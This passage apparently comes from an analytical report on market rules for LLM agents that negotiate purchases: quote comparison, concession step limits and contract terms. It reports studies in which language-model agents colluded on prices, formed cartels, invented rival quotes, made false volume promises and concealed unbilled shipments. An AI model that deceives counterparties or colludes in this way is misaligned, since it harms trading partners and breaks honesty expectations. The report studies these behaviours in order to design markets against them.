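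People were also more likely to stop after seeing 30 prices than after seeing 10, although the lowest price and the overall distribution were the same. A high minimum count could therefore make a principal too confident in its agent, because a long list seems thorough even if the agent searched in the wrong places.

Hajaj and colleagues assume that a website will almost never hide its lowest price, because a shopper who visits another site would then buy there. An agent doesn't face that risk when its principal relies on it alone. The remedy is for sellers to submit quotes to a record that the principal can read and the agent can't edit. A checker could then compare the quotes the agent received with those it reported, instead of seeing only the latter.

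The experiment with simulated shoppers suggests that selective disclosure could mislead a program that estimates prices this way, but it doesn't cover language models, and it concerns websites that conceal prices by design. Huang and colleagues' drone, which misreported locations to its teammate, is closer to an agent that conceals things on its own initiative, though no purchase was involved.

### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

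Sellers can also defeat the rule even when their quotes are binding, comparable and complete, and come from firms with different owners. They only have to expect that a price cut now will lead to lower prices later.

Suppose n suppliers with a cost of 40 all quote 120 for a standard part, and every buyer asks k of them at random. Each supplier wins 1/n of the purchases. A supplier that quotes 119 instead wins every purchase for which a buyer asks it, a share of k/n, so its profit rises almost k-fold. Then the others notice and cut their prices to 40, after which nobody makes a profit. Let δ be the weight a supplier gives to profit in the next period relative to profit now. Keeping the price at 120 forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) times one period's profit, and undercutting is worth about k times. No supplier gains by undercutting if

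1/(1 − δ) ≥ k, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/k.

High prices can last if δ is at least 0.5 with two quotes per purchase, 0.67 with three, or 0.9 with ten. A higher count therefore makes coordination harder. This advantage doesn't appear when suppliers meet only once. But a higher count may not be enough if suppliers change prices every hour, because an hour's delay hardly reduces the value of a profit and δ is therefore close to 1. Coordination is harder if a supplier can cut its price for a long time before the others notice.

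A checker would find no messages and no false quotes. The quotes might be almost identical, but competing suppliers' quotes would be too, since each would charge close to cost. To tell whether the suppliers are competing, the checker would need to know their costs, which they keep private.

The calculation shows that high prices can last, but charging 40 forever is also stable, so the outcome depends on how sellers behave. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let sellers set prices with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions pay best over time. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

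### Pricing experiments with language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced Q-learning with GPT-4. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself notes for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. Each unit cost 1, but the competitive price was 1.47 because the two products were not perfect substitutes. A monopolist selling both would have charged 1.92.

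Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first prompt emphasized avoiding actions that hurt profitability, and the second included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was about 1.69 with the second prompt and substantially higher with the first, which also produced profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could therefore raise prices through wording that seems harmless.

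To find out why the agents' prices were high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The agents' written plans to avoid price wars were therefore a cause of the high prices.

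The agents retaliated less than the theory assumes. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and by about 0.02 in the long run if the rival kept its lower price. These cuts are far smaller than a collapse to cost. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that would not have happened.

The tendency to price above the competitive level persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a newer and much more capable model. With the first prompt, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

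They also tested repeated first-price auctions, which are closer to procurement by sealed quotes. Two bidders valued an item equally, so competition should have raised their bids to that value and left no profit. The bidders kept an average profit of 11.5% of the value when the prompt emphasised that lower bids cost less, but 0.6% when it emphasised that higher bids win more often.

Huang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that resembles a market for a standard part. Three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds, and the lowest price won the sale. The sellers could also send each other short messages. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the rounds or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs met this test with a basic prompt, none of five did when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five did when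 it also gave them a patient personality.

These numbers are too small to establish that the personality mattered. If the second and third prompts had the same effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The messages also make it hard to call the behaviour tacit, as Huang and colleagues do. In other simulations, described in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one seller's agent messaged another to propose that they all ask 63 in the next cycle, and models from every major developer formed cartels.

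Sellers can also divide the market instead of agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which LLM firms that sold several products came to specialise in different ones, without communicating directly. A buyer might get quotes from three such firms even though only one was seriously trying to sell the product it needed.

### How realistic the experiments are

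One objection is that these agents are too similar, since competing firms use different software. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions may coordinate easily because each behaves as the other expects. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They varied how far ahead the agents looked, what they could see and how many there were.

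| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full market data, one with limited data | 7% |
| One LLM agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues found that most differences between sellers weakened coordination but did not eliminate it. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. These findings give a market designer some reason to prefer sellers with different algorithms and objectives, but no reason to rely on differences in capability.

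The number of sellers mattered most. Prices were highest with three, which is also a common number in quote requirements. This may be partly because the gap between competitive and monopoly prices often widens as sellers join, so three have more to gain from coordinating than two. Coordination took longer with three sellers than with two, and it never became stable with five. These figures concern the number of sellers in the market, and a rule that makes buyers ask five sellers can't add sellers to a market that has only three.

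Another objection is that the products in Fish and colleagues' experiment differ, which softens competition from the start. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used identical products, so the cheapest seller won every sale. They first matched seven conventional learning algorithms against each other and themselves. Prices ended near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings, although some pairings took hundreds of thousands of periods to reach that level.

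Language models didn't reliably follow this pattern. Agents that set a new price every period and saw their rival's full price history kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive level. Some mixed pairs also kept prices above cost. In these pairs, one agent set a high price, the other repeatedly sold just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win sales before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They conclude that auditing an agent's model and prompt is not enough, because the information it receives and how often it acts also affect prices.

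Two remaining differences from procurement probably make it easier for sellers to coordinate in the experiments than in many real purchases. Most of these sellers meet hundreds of times and learn each other's prices, while suppliers of a specialised part may compete only a few times a year and never see a rival's quote. The buyers are also mostly formulas that convert prices into sales, so they can't haggle, look for a new supplier or refuse to buy until prices fall.

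Field evidence suggests that the concern also applies outside simulations. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, in which pricing algorithms raised margins only if all local competitors used them. Petrol prices are public and change often, so the market is close to the conditions in the experiments, but the software predates LLM agents.

People and agents both have an incentive to avoid price wars, and the experiments are direct evidence that LLM agents can respond to it when they post prices. Whether they would do the same when negotiating separately with buyers that must compare a minimum number of sellers is conjecture, because none of these experiments imposed that rule. A buyer's platform might even help sellers coordinate. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 paper by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn complementary ways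 to exploit the biases of LLM shopping agents.

If the experiments are a good guide, a market should show quotes only to the buyer, so that a supplier can cut its price without provoking the others. But a buyer often gets a better price by telling one supplier what another has offered, which reveals the cut. The market could let the buyer disclose the best competing price once, just before final offers. Suppliers would still learn about their rivals' prices, but less often, and a supplier that wanted to undercut the others could wait for the final round.

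## Limits on how far and how fast an offer may move

Comparing suppliers does little for a buyer when only one can deliver the part. A limit on how offers may move still applies in that case, because it restricts the bargaining itself. A market could impose any of the four such rules in the table, where a(t) is the supplier's ask in round t. The conditions for the buyer's offers mirror those for the supplier's asks.

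| Rule | Condition on the supplier's ask | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum step | a(t−1) − a(t) ≤ d | prevents sudden large concessions |
| Minimum step | a(t−1) − a(t) ≥ e | prevents stalling |
| Total limit | a(1) − a(t) ≤ D | keeps the price near the opening ask |
| Ban on retreating | a(t) ≤ a(t−1) | prevents an agent from withdrawing a better offer |

A bounded concession, as defined earlier, is a maximum step or a total limit. A minimum step does the opposite by forcing agents to concede. A ban on retreating lets agents concede as much or as little as they like, but not take a concession back.

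### Protocols and curves for conceding

Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, described the monotonic concession protocol. As *A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) explains it, each agent begins with the offer it likes best. If the offers don't satisfy both sides, at least one agent has to propose something better for the other and worse for itself. Agents may not take back a concession, and if neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

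The protocol doesn't settle which agent should concede. Rosenschein and Zlotkin borrowed an answer from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who compared how much each side would lose if the talks failed. An agent's risk is

(gain from its own offer − gain from the other side's offer) / gain from its own offer.

This is the highest chance of a breakdown at which an agent would still rather insist on its own offer than accept the other agent's. The agent with the lower risk concedes just enough to make the other agent's risk lower than its own. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) uses the idea to group parts of a program into modules, with an agent conceding only when it would lose less by doing so than by breaking off.

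For the familiar part, with a cost of 40 and a ceiling of 120, suppose the supplier asks 115 and the buyer offers 50. The supplier would gain 75 from its own ask and 10 from the buyer's offer, so its risk is 65/75, or 0.87. The buyer would gain 70 from its own offer and 5 from the supplier's ask, so its risk is 65/70, or 0.93. The supplier has the lower risk, so it concedes. In whole units, it has to drop to 109 to bring the buyer's risk (0.84) below its own (0.86), and then it is the buyer's turn to concede. If both continue, they meet at 80 after 31 concessions, nearly all of them steps of 2.

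These calculations require both agents to know both reservation prices. If the buyer claims a ceiling of 100 and the supplier believes it, they meet at 70 instead. The protocol is therefore as vulnerable to misreporting as the rule that splits the difference between two reports.

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, gave agents ways to concede without knowing the other side's limit. One is to follow a curve that depends only on the time left. In a simple version, a buyer that opens at b, has a ceiling of m and can change its offer K times makes its offer after k changes

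b + (m − b)(k/K)^(1/β).

The buyer concedes mostly at the end if β is less than 1 and mostly at the start if β is greater than 1. Suppose the buyer opens at 45 and has ten offers, so it has nine moves to get from there to 120.

| β | First move | Last move | Last offer if no move may exceed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 15.7 | 83 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 90 |
| 2 | 25 | 4.3 | 90 |

Covering 75 in nine moves takes an average of 8.3 per move, so a maximum step of 5 interferes with every curve. The limit has the largest effect on the buyer that waits, because an agent can't carry unused movement from early rounds into later ones.

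The shape of a concession curve is easy to get wrong. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule-based agent in a simulated freight market. The agent's acceptance threshold shrinks in proportion to (1 − τ/T)², where τ/T is the fraction of time used. This formula makes the threshold fall quickly at first and slowly near the end, with three quarters of the total concession made by the halfway point, but the paper describes the opposite pattern. The agent earned the lowest average margin of nine strategies when it sold transport in a balanced market, although the experiment doesn't show that the curve was the cause.

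### What a maximum step is meant to prevent

A maximum step is mainly meant to stop an agent from being talked into a sudden large concession. Suppose the buyer's agent has offered 66 when the supplier's agent writes that a factory has closed and that the last part, priced at 119, will sell within minutes. A persuadable agent might pay 119 immediately. If no offer or acceptance may differ by more than 5 from the agent's previous offer, the message can raise the buyer's next offer to 71 at most. The buyer's software, or a person, then has time to check the story. A persistent supplier can still get another 5 in each later round, so the rule slows manipulation more than it prevents it.

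Language models respond to the wording of messages. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated prices with a program that chose its offers by formula. A separate model put those offers into words, so the messages never affected the program's prices. All 13 models got less of the surplus when the messages reflected the program's true attitude than when they revealed little. The losses ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points, and nine were large enough to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. The losses are averages over many negotiations, so they don't show how often an agent gives in all at once.

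A maximum step can't prevent expensive mistakes that involve no concession. In de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' market, one trained agent that bought transport opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and its counterpart accepted immediately. In the balanced market, this agent earned an average profit of $788, while the other eight strategies earned between $1,039 and $1,125. A price cap is also a more direct way than a maximum step to prevent the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu's weakest models sometimes accepted. A maximum step mainly helps to avoid prices that the principal could afford but didn't need to pay.

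### A supplier that can't come down

The same limit can help a supplier that knows the buyer's ceiling. Suppose the negotiation lasts ten rounds, the supplier speaks first in each, and neither side's offer may move by more than 5 per round. The supplier can change its ask nine times, so its lowest possible final ask is

a(10) = a(1) − 9 × 5 = a(1) − 45.

A seller that opens at 165 can't ask less than 120, which is the buyer's ceiling, and it can truthfully tell the buyer that the market forbids it to go lower. A buyer that opens at 45 reaches only 90 in round ten, even if it raises its offer as fast as the rules allow.

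If the limit covers acceptance, there is no price at which these two can trade, and they lose a surplus of 80. More generally, with T rounds and a maximum step of d, they can trade only if

a(1) − b(1) ≤ 2(T − 1)d,

where b(1) is the buyer's opening offer. Here the right-hand side is 90 and the opening offers are 120 apart.

A buyer that understands the rule can avoid the breakdown, but only by accepting what is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it price from the supplier. Suppose the supplier opens at 160, so that it can come down only to 115 by round ten. The buyer sees this before making its first offer. It can open at 70, reach 115 in round ten and keep 5 of the surplus, but if it opens any lower, it gets nothing.

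If the limit doesn't apply to acceptance, the two can always trade. The supplier asks 115 in round ten, and the buyer can accept or leave without the part. But although the supplier may not ask for less than 115, it may still accept less. If the market lets the supplier respond to the buyer's offer in round ten, the buyer can offer 90, and the supplier does better to accept than to refuse. The supplier's advantage then depends on who makes the last offer.

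Without a limit on steps, a perfectly rational supplier that knew the ceiling and made the last offer could ask 119 in round ten. Real agents often concede anyway, as the informed agents did in *Used Car Salesbots?* and in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A maximum step would make holding out easier, because a supplier that opened high enough couldn't give in later.

Thomas Schelling (1960) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* why losing the ability to concede can be an advantage. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, she has to sell at that price or find another buyer. Such a commitment works if the bargainer can't undo it, the other side can see it, and the other side hasn't already made one of its own. A step limit makes the first two conditions easy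 to meet, because the market blocks any larger move and everyone knows the limit and the deadline, and the supplier meets the third by speaking first.

A buyer could use the same tactic if it made the first offer and the limit also applied to accepting offers. If it opened at 0, it could pay no more than 45, so a supplier with a cost of 40 could gain at most 5. If both sides commit without seeing what the other has done, they can easily end up with no deal.

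The limit also makes information about the other side more valuable. Suppose the supplier knows only that ceilings are spread evenly between 0 and 160. Its most profitable final ask is 100, so it opens at 145 and comes down to 100, and a buyer with a ceiling of 120 keeps 20. If the supplier learns that buyer's ceiling, it can open at 164, finish at 119 and leave the buyer with 1. By the broader definition, the supplier is exploiting an information asymmetry, and the rule helps it do so.

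The main drawback of this strategy is the delay. A supplier that opens at 160 and sells at 115 in round ten gains 75. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, that gain is worth only about 29 at round one, less than the 40 from an immediate even split. The strategy is better than the even split if the discount factor is above about 0.93. Agents that exchange ten offers in a minute lose almost nothing by waiting, so their factor is probably very close to 1.

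### Can a different limit avoid this?

More rounds or larger steps don't solve the problem on their own, because the supplier can open higher to compensate. With twenty rounds, it would open at 215 instead of 165 to make 120 its lowest possible ask. A limit of D on total movement is worse, because a supplier that opens at 120 + D is committed immediately rather than at the deadline.

A cap on opening offers delays a supplier's commitment to a high price but doesn't prevent it. Suppose no ask may exceed 125. A supplier that opens there could come down to 80 by round ten, so its opening no longer commits it to a high price. But if it is still asking 125 in round eight, it can't ask less than 115 in round ten. The buyer can also hold its offer, and the two agents may then have too few rounds left to reach a deal.

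A cap also needs a reference price. In De Avila-Armenta and colleagues' simulation, carriers, which sell transport, may ask only for prices within 7.5% of the route's average, so on a route that averages $2,000 they have to stay between $1,850 and $2,150. This works in a simulation because the designer sets the average. For a specialised part with few past sales, whoever runs the market would have to guess the average, and too low a cap would exclude suppliers whose costs really are high.

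Adding a minimum step of 3 would force the supplier to lower its price every round. If it started at 125, it could ask for at most 98 in round ten, so a buyer with a ceiling of 120 would gain at least 22. The supplier could threaten to leave before then, but if its cost were 40, it would gain 58 by staying, so the buyer has little reason to believe the threat. But a supplier with a cost of 105 would have to ask for less than its cost from round eight on. If the buyer waits for the price to fall, this supplier leaves and a worthwhile trade is lost. The market can't exempt suppliers that have reached their cost without knowing what that cost is. Together, the cap and the minimum step largely determine the final price, much as a fixed price would.

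The maximum step could also be defined as a share of the gap between the two offers. If each agent may close up to a quarter of the gap per round, a supplier that opens at 165 against an offer of 45 could come down to 54 in nine moves, even if the buyer never moved, so it could no longer claim that the rule prevents it from reaching a reasonable price. But the supplier's first step could be 30, and an agent facing an extreme demand could be talked into a step just as large. Letting agents break off and start again with new opening offers has the same drawback, because a manipulative message can persuade an agent to restart.

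All of these changes involve the same trade-off. A limit that stops an agent from making a large concession in response to a misleading message also stops it from making one to save a good deal. The rules could let an agent exceed the limit only with its principal's approval. The principal could then refuse a concession based on a false story and approve one that rescues the purchase. A supplier could no longer say that it was unable to go lower, only that nobody had approved a lower price. But approval requires a person's attention, which is scarce for the small contracts that firms hand to agents.

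### How language models open and concede

The strategy of opening at 165 works even if the number doesn't influence the buyer. If the number also pulls the buyer's offers upwards, an extreme opening helps the seller in a second way. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of anchoring in negotiations between two copies of the same model. The seller's limit was a random number between 20 and 40, the buyer's was between 60 and 80, and the seller always spoke first. The study expressed the first ask and the final price as fractions of the distance between the two limits and compared them across 100 games. The rank correlation was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that both measures put the games in the same order.

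These correlations probably overstate how much the first ask influences the price. Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers tended to open at round numbers, especially 50, whatever their limit was. Suppose a seller always opened at 50 and sold at 48. The two fractions would be 0.25 and 0.20 with limits of 40 and 80, but 0.75 and 0.70 with limits of 20 and 60. The fractions rise together even though neither price has changed, because both depend on the same limits. The final prices stayed close to the first asks, but an opening of 50 was also near the middle of the range, where a fair bargain might end anyway.

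Changing the opening strategy is a better test. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed seller agents to use anchoring and found that it influenced language models as it does people. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that the side that makes the first offer has a consistent advantage, and that first offers explain most of the variation in final prices. This is fairly good evidence that openings matter, but it comes from negotiations without a limit on steps, so it supports the argument about extreme openings only by analogy.

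*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* finds that, beyond a moderate number of turns, each further turn is associated with a lower chance of agreement. This might be because difficult negotiations take longer, rather than because length causes failure. If length does contribute, limiting offers to small steps would reduce the number of deals by prolonging negotiations, even between agents that open with reasonable offers.

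Models also differ widely in how they concede. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several small OpenAI models in a negotiation where the seller's floor was $225,000 and the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits was $230,000. People opened near the midpoint, held their position for long stretches, then made sharp concessions and consistently settled at $230,000. The model buyers all opened at the seller's floor, and some model sellers revealed their floor early despite instructions not to. On an index where higher scores mean firmer bargaining, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer.

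A cap on how far each offer may move would help an agent that concedes as easily as GPT-4.1-mini did. It would also rule out the sharp concessions that people made in this experiment. These models are old by 2026 standards, so the differences may not reflect how current agents concede, but they suggest that one limit is unlikely to suit every agent.

### Experiments that restrict how offers move

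None of these studies compares LLM agents' results in markets with and without a maximum step. The closest direct evidence concerns bans on retreating from an earlier offer. In de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' market, a carrier may never raise its ask, and a shipper, which buys transport, may never lower its offer. An agent that breaks the rule forfeits the negotiation. Carriers must also stay within 7.5% of the average price, which limits their total movement to 15% of that price.

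Nine language models negotiated under these rules alongside programmed and trained strategies. The models did significantly worse than the two strongest of those strategies in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. Some of the losses may reflect technical problems, since one model almost always ran out of time. Even so, restricting how offers could move did not put weak and strong negotiators on equal terms. The experiment can't show whether the restrictions narrowed the gap, because every negotiation used the same ones.

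Zhang and colleagues also forbid retreats and always enforce the ban on the simulated counterpart. Three simple programs in their study move 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. A buyer that had opened at 45 with a ceiling of 120 would next offer 45.75, 52.50 or 67.50. When a worthwhile deal existed, the 1% program reached a deal 92.2% of the time and captured 27% of the surplus on average. The 10% program reached a deal 94.5% of the time and captured 29%, and the 30% program reached a deal 99.9% of the time and captured 39%.

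Conceding in small steps lost these programs deals and didn't get them better prices. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, the 1% program captured 30% of the surplus, compared with 39% for the 30% program. This is evidence about a cautious strategy, not a market rule, because the counterpart didn't have to take small steps too. The result also depends on the simulator, whose counterpart considers the agent's speed and rigidity when deciding whether to accept. Still, it suggests that market designers shouldn't assume slower concessions protect the agent that makes them.

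*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* comes closest to limiting concessions themselves. Its bargaining protocol forbids an agent to make its offer worse for itself two turns in a row unless it states a reason. The paper doesn't measure the effect of this rule separately from its other checks. Its agents divide two goods that they value differently, so they can often improve an offer for the other side without making it worse for themselves. When price is the only issue, every concession makes the offer worse for the agent making it. The agent would then need a reason whenever it conceded twice in a row, although repeated concessions are how the monotonic concession protocol reaches a deal. An LLM agent could also supply a plausible reason each time, including one that the other side had just suggested.

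## Terms, claims and agent settings that the rules leave free

Both rules restrict the price or the steps that lead to it. But a purchase also involves delivery dates, warranties and extra charges, and agents exchange messages that neither rule covers. The agents' principals choose which model negotiates and what to tell it. If a rule stops a party from using private information to get a better price, the party may use it in one of these other areas instead, which is called displacement.

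Displaced exploitation can do more damage than the exploitation it replaces. Suppose competing quotes lower the price of the replacement part from 96 to 50. The supplier could save 20 by using reconditioned components, which would cost the buyer an expected 40 in breakdowns. A buyer that discovers this never returns, while a satisfied buyer has a 60% chance of ordering again after each purchase, or 1.5 further orders on average. At a price of 96, the supplier earns 56 per order, so cheating would lose it 84 in future profit to save 20. Cheating becomes profitable at a price of 50, because the supplier earns only 10 per order and would lose only 15.

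If the supplier cheats, the buyer loses 40 of the 46 it saved on the price, and total surplus falls from 80 to 60. The reconditioned components count as exploitation even by the strict definition because they destroy surplus, whereas the old price of 96 only moved it from the buyer to the supplier.

The main experiments on these freedoms ran without either market rule. They show how LLM agents use the freedoms, but they provide evidence only by analogy of what agents would do if a rule restricted the price.

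### Contract terms

Sellers can make their quotes harder to compare by moving part of the price into separate charges, a practice economists call obfuscation. Suppose competing suppliers with a cost of 40 all add a handling charge of 30 at the last step, and half of the buying agents know how to avoid it. The charge brings in 15 per order on average, so competition pushes the quoted price down to 25. Careful agents pay 25 and the others pay 55. Suppliers gain nothing overall, but the principals of careless agents subsidise the principals of careful ones.

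Suppliers do gain if the extra charges leave some agents unable to tell which quote is cheapest. Such an agent is in much the same position as one with a single quote. In Burdett and Judd's model, the average price is 56 instead of 40 if 20% of buyers are in this position. Requiring more quotes wouldn't help these buyers, because they already have several and can't compare them.

A market could require every quote to include all unavoidable charges. It would also have to define what the price covers, such as delivery within five days and a one-year warranty, because suppliers could otherwise turn these into optional extras. This would make quotes comparable but disadvantage buyers with unusual needs. For example, a firm that would rather collect the part itself would still have to pay for delivery.

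When the rules limit how far an agent can move its price, the freedom to change other terms can be useful. A supplier whose ask can't fall below 120 could add free installation worth 30 to the buyer and save a deal that the limit would have blocked. But the same freedom can be exploited. An agent that can raise its offer by only 5 might still be misled into agreeing to buy only from one supplier for two years. To prevent this, the market would have to convert every term into money, and often only the buyer knows what an exclusive contract would cost it.

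### Goods that don't match the quote

A supplier can also quote a complete price and then deliver less than it promised. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which an LLM agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for a year, buying all its stock by messaging suppliers. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some of these quote prices in the same range as honest suppliers, then ship only 60% to 70% of the order or send defective goods that customers return at least 40% of the time.

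Comparing prices doesn't expose such suppliers. If one quotes 75 per unit and delivers 65% of the order, each unit that arrives costs the buyer about 115, but the quote still beats honest offers of 80 and 90. In the simulation, these suppliers have the same price floors as honest ones. A real supplier that ships less also spends less, so it could undercut honest competitors, and requiring buyers to compare a minimum number of offers would then steer orders towards it.

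Fan and colleagues tested 18 models for five simulated years each. Claude Opus 4.7 sent 0.12% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, while Qwen3.5-Plus sent 20.11%. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 18.48% and still finished with the most money, so a principal that looks only at profit might not notice the problem. All the models approached fraudulent suppliers about as often as chance would predict, but Opus 4.7 placed orders after 4.0% of these approaches and GPT-5.6 Sol after 31.7%. The spending figures are rough, since the standard deviation across runs was larger than the average for 15 of the 18 models.

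The agents were also slow to stop buying from suppliers that cheated them. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. This is partly because the simulation pools deliveries of the same item and never tells the agent which supplier sent a bad batch. But if real agents have similar trouble, a supplier that cheats has little future business to lose at any price.

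Agents in the simulation pay suppliers in full as soon as they agree on a deal. A market could hold the payment until the buyer had counted and inspected the goods. This should work well against short deliveries, but less well against defects that take weeks to appear. It would also make honest suppliers wait longer for their money.

Holding payments would also give buying agents a way to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by a company that tests AI agents, describes how GPT-6 Sol kept goods its suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments as a matter of policy. Agents like these might also falsely report missing goods if that let them withhold payment, so the market would need an independent check on deliveries.

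### Forecasts and cancellations

Contract terms can also favour the buyer. In *What Terms To Focus Upon When A Supplier Has Little Leverage* (2026), the law firm Masuda, Funai, Eifert & Mitchell warns suppliers about contracts that let the buyer cancel at will, deduct money from invoices or change the specification. It also warns about forecasts that don't commit the buyer to anything. A buyer can easily exploit private information in a forecast, because it usually knows more than the supplier about its own future orders.

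Inside Retail's *How much cash does it take to supply a supermarket?* quotes an adviser, Gerard Collins, on how much sales volume can matter. In his example, a manufacturer charges a supermarket $1.80 per unit and spends $1.40 making and delivering it. At 100,000 units a month, the manufacturer earns $15,000, which implies other costs of $25,000. It breaks even at 62,500 units and could lose money at 60,000.

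Suppose the supermarket expects to order 60,000 units but forecasts 100,000. The manufacturer would have to charge about $2.07 per unit to earn $15,000 on the smaller quantity, so the false forecast saves the supermarket about 27 cents per unit. Collecting several quotes would not protect suppliers, because they would all base their prices on the same forecast.

Collins suggests an enforceable minimum purchase to protect the supplier. A market could require one whenever a buyer uses a forecast to get a discount. This would make false forecasts expensive, but an honest buyer unsure about demand would have to either forecast cautiously and pay more or risk paying for goods it couldn't sell.

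A contract also has to specify what happens if one side backs out. Ponka (2009) studied rules for this, called decommitment policies, in markets where software agents buy and sell services (*Commitment Models and Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation Strategies in Dynamic Service Markets*). One possible policy lets either side leave for a fee.

Suppose a supplier has agreed to sell the part for 80 to a buyer with a ceiling of 120 and no other source. If the fee for leaving the deal is 40, the buyer's full gain from the deal, the supplier leaves only if someone else offers more than 120. If the fee is 20, the supplier would leave for an offer of 105 from a firm with a ceiling of 110. The original buyer would lose its gain of 40 and receive only 20, and total surplus would fall from 80 to 70.

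A fee of 40 works better here, but the market can't calculate it without knowing the original buyer's ceiling, which the buyer has a reason to overstate. Ponka also considers how such policies affect whether the parties sign a contract, whom they choose, and how much they rely on the contract. Full compensation might stop wasteful cancellations but leave the buyer with little reason to arrange a backup supplier.

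### Claims made during a negotiation

A minimum comparison count makes an agent's false claim to have a cheaper quote more believable, because every buyer has to collect several quotes. Suppose a supplier with a cost of 40 is asking 96, and the buyer's agent claims that a rival has quoted 70. If the supplier matches this price, it earns 30 for certain. If it refuses, it earns 56 when the claim is false and nothing when the claim is true. It should therefore match if it thinks the claim is more than 46% likely to be true.

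Current models invent rival quotes. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 had all lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

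In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused, but Opus then told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched this false price, which was 26% below what Opus was paying. In another run, Opus multiplied real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45, then told another supplier that it was already paying $2.45.

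False promises of future orders can work in the same way as a false forecast. According to Claude World's summary of an earlier Vending-Bench report, Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company. The model had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier.

Models can do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests and earned the most, an average of $15,515, compared with $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was much more honest than its predecessors but made less money. The next Claude model that Andon Labs reported on, Fable 5, went back to inventing a rival quote, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. A supplier therefore could not predict how honest a model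 is from how capable it is.

Improving one kind of behaviour may also leave another unchanged. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* notes that Opus 5 also invented quotes, so the newer model's lying seems to have carried over rather than replaced the cartels.

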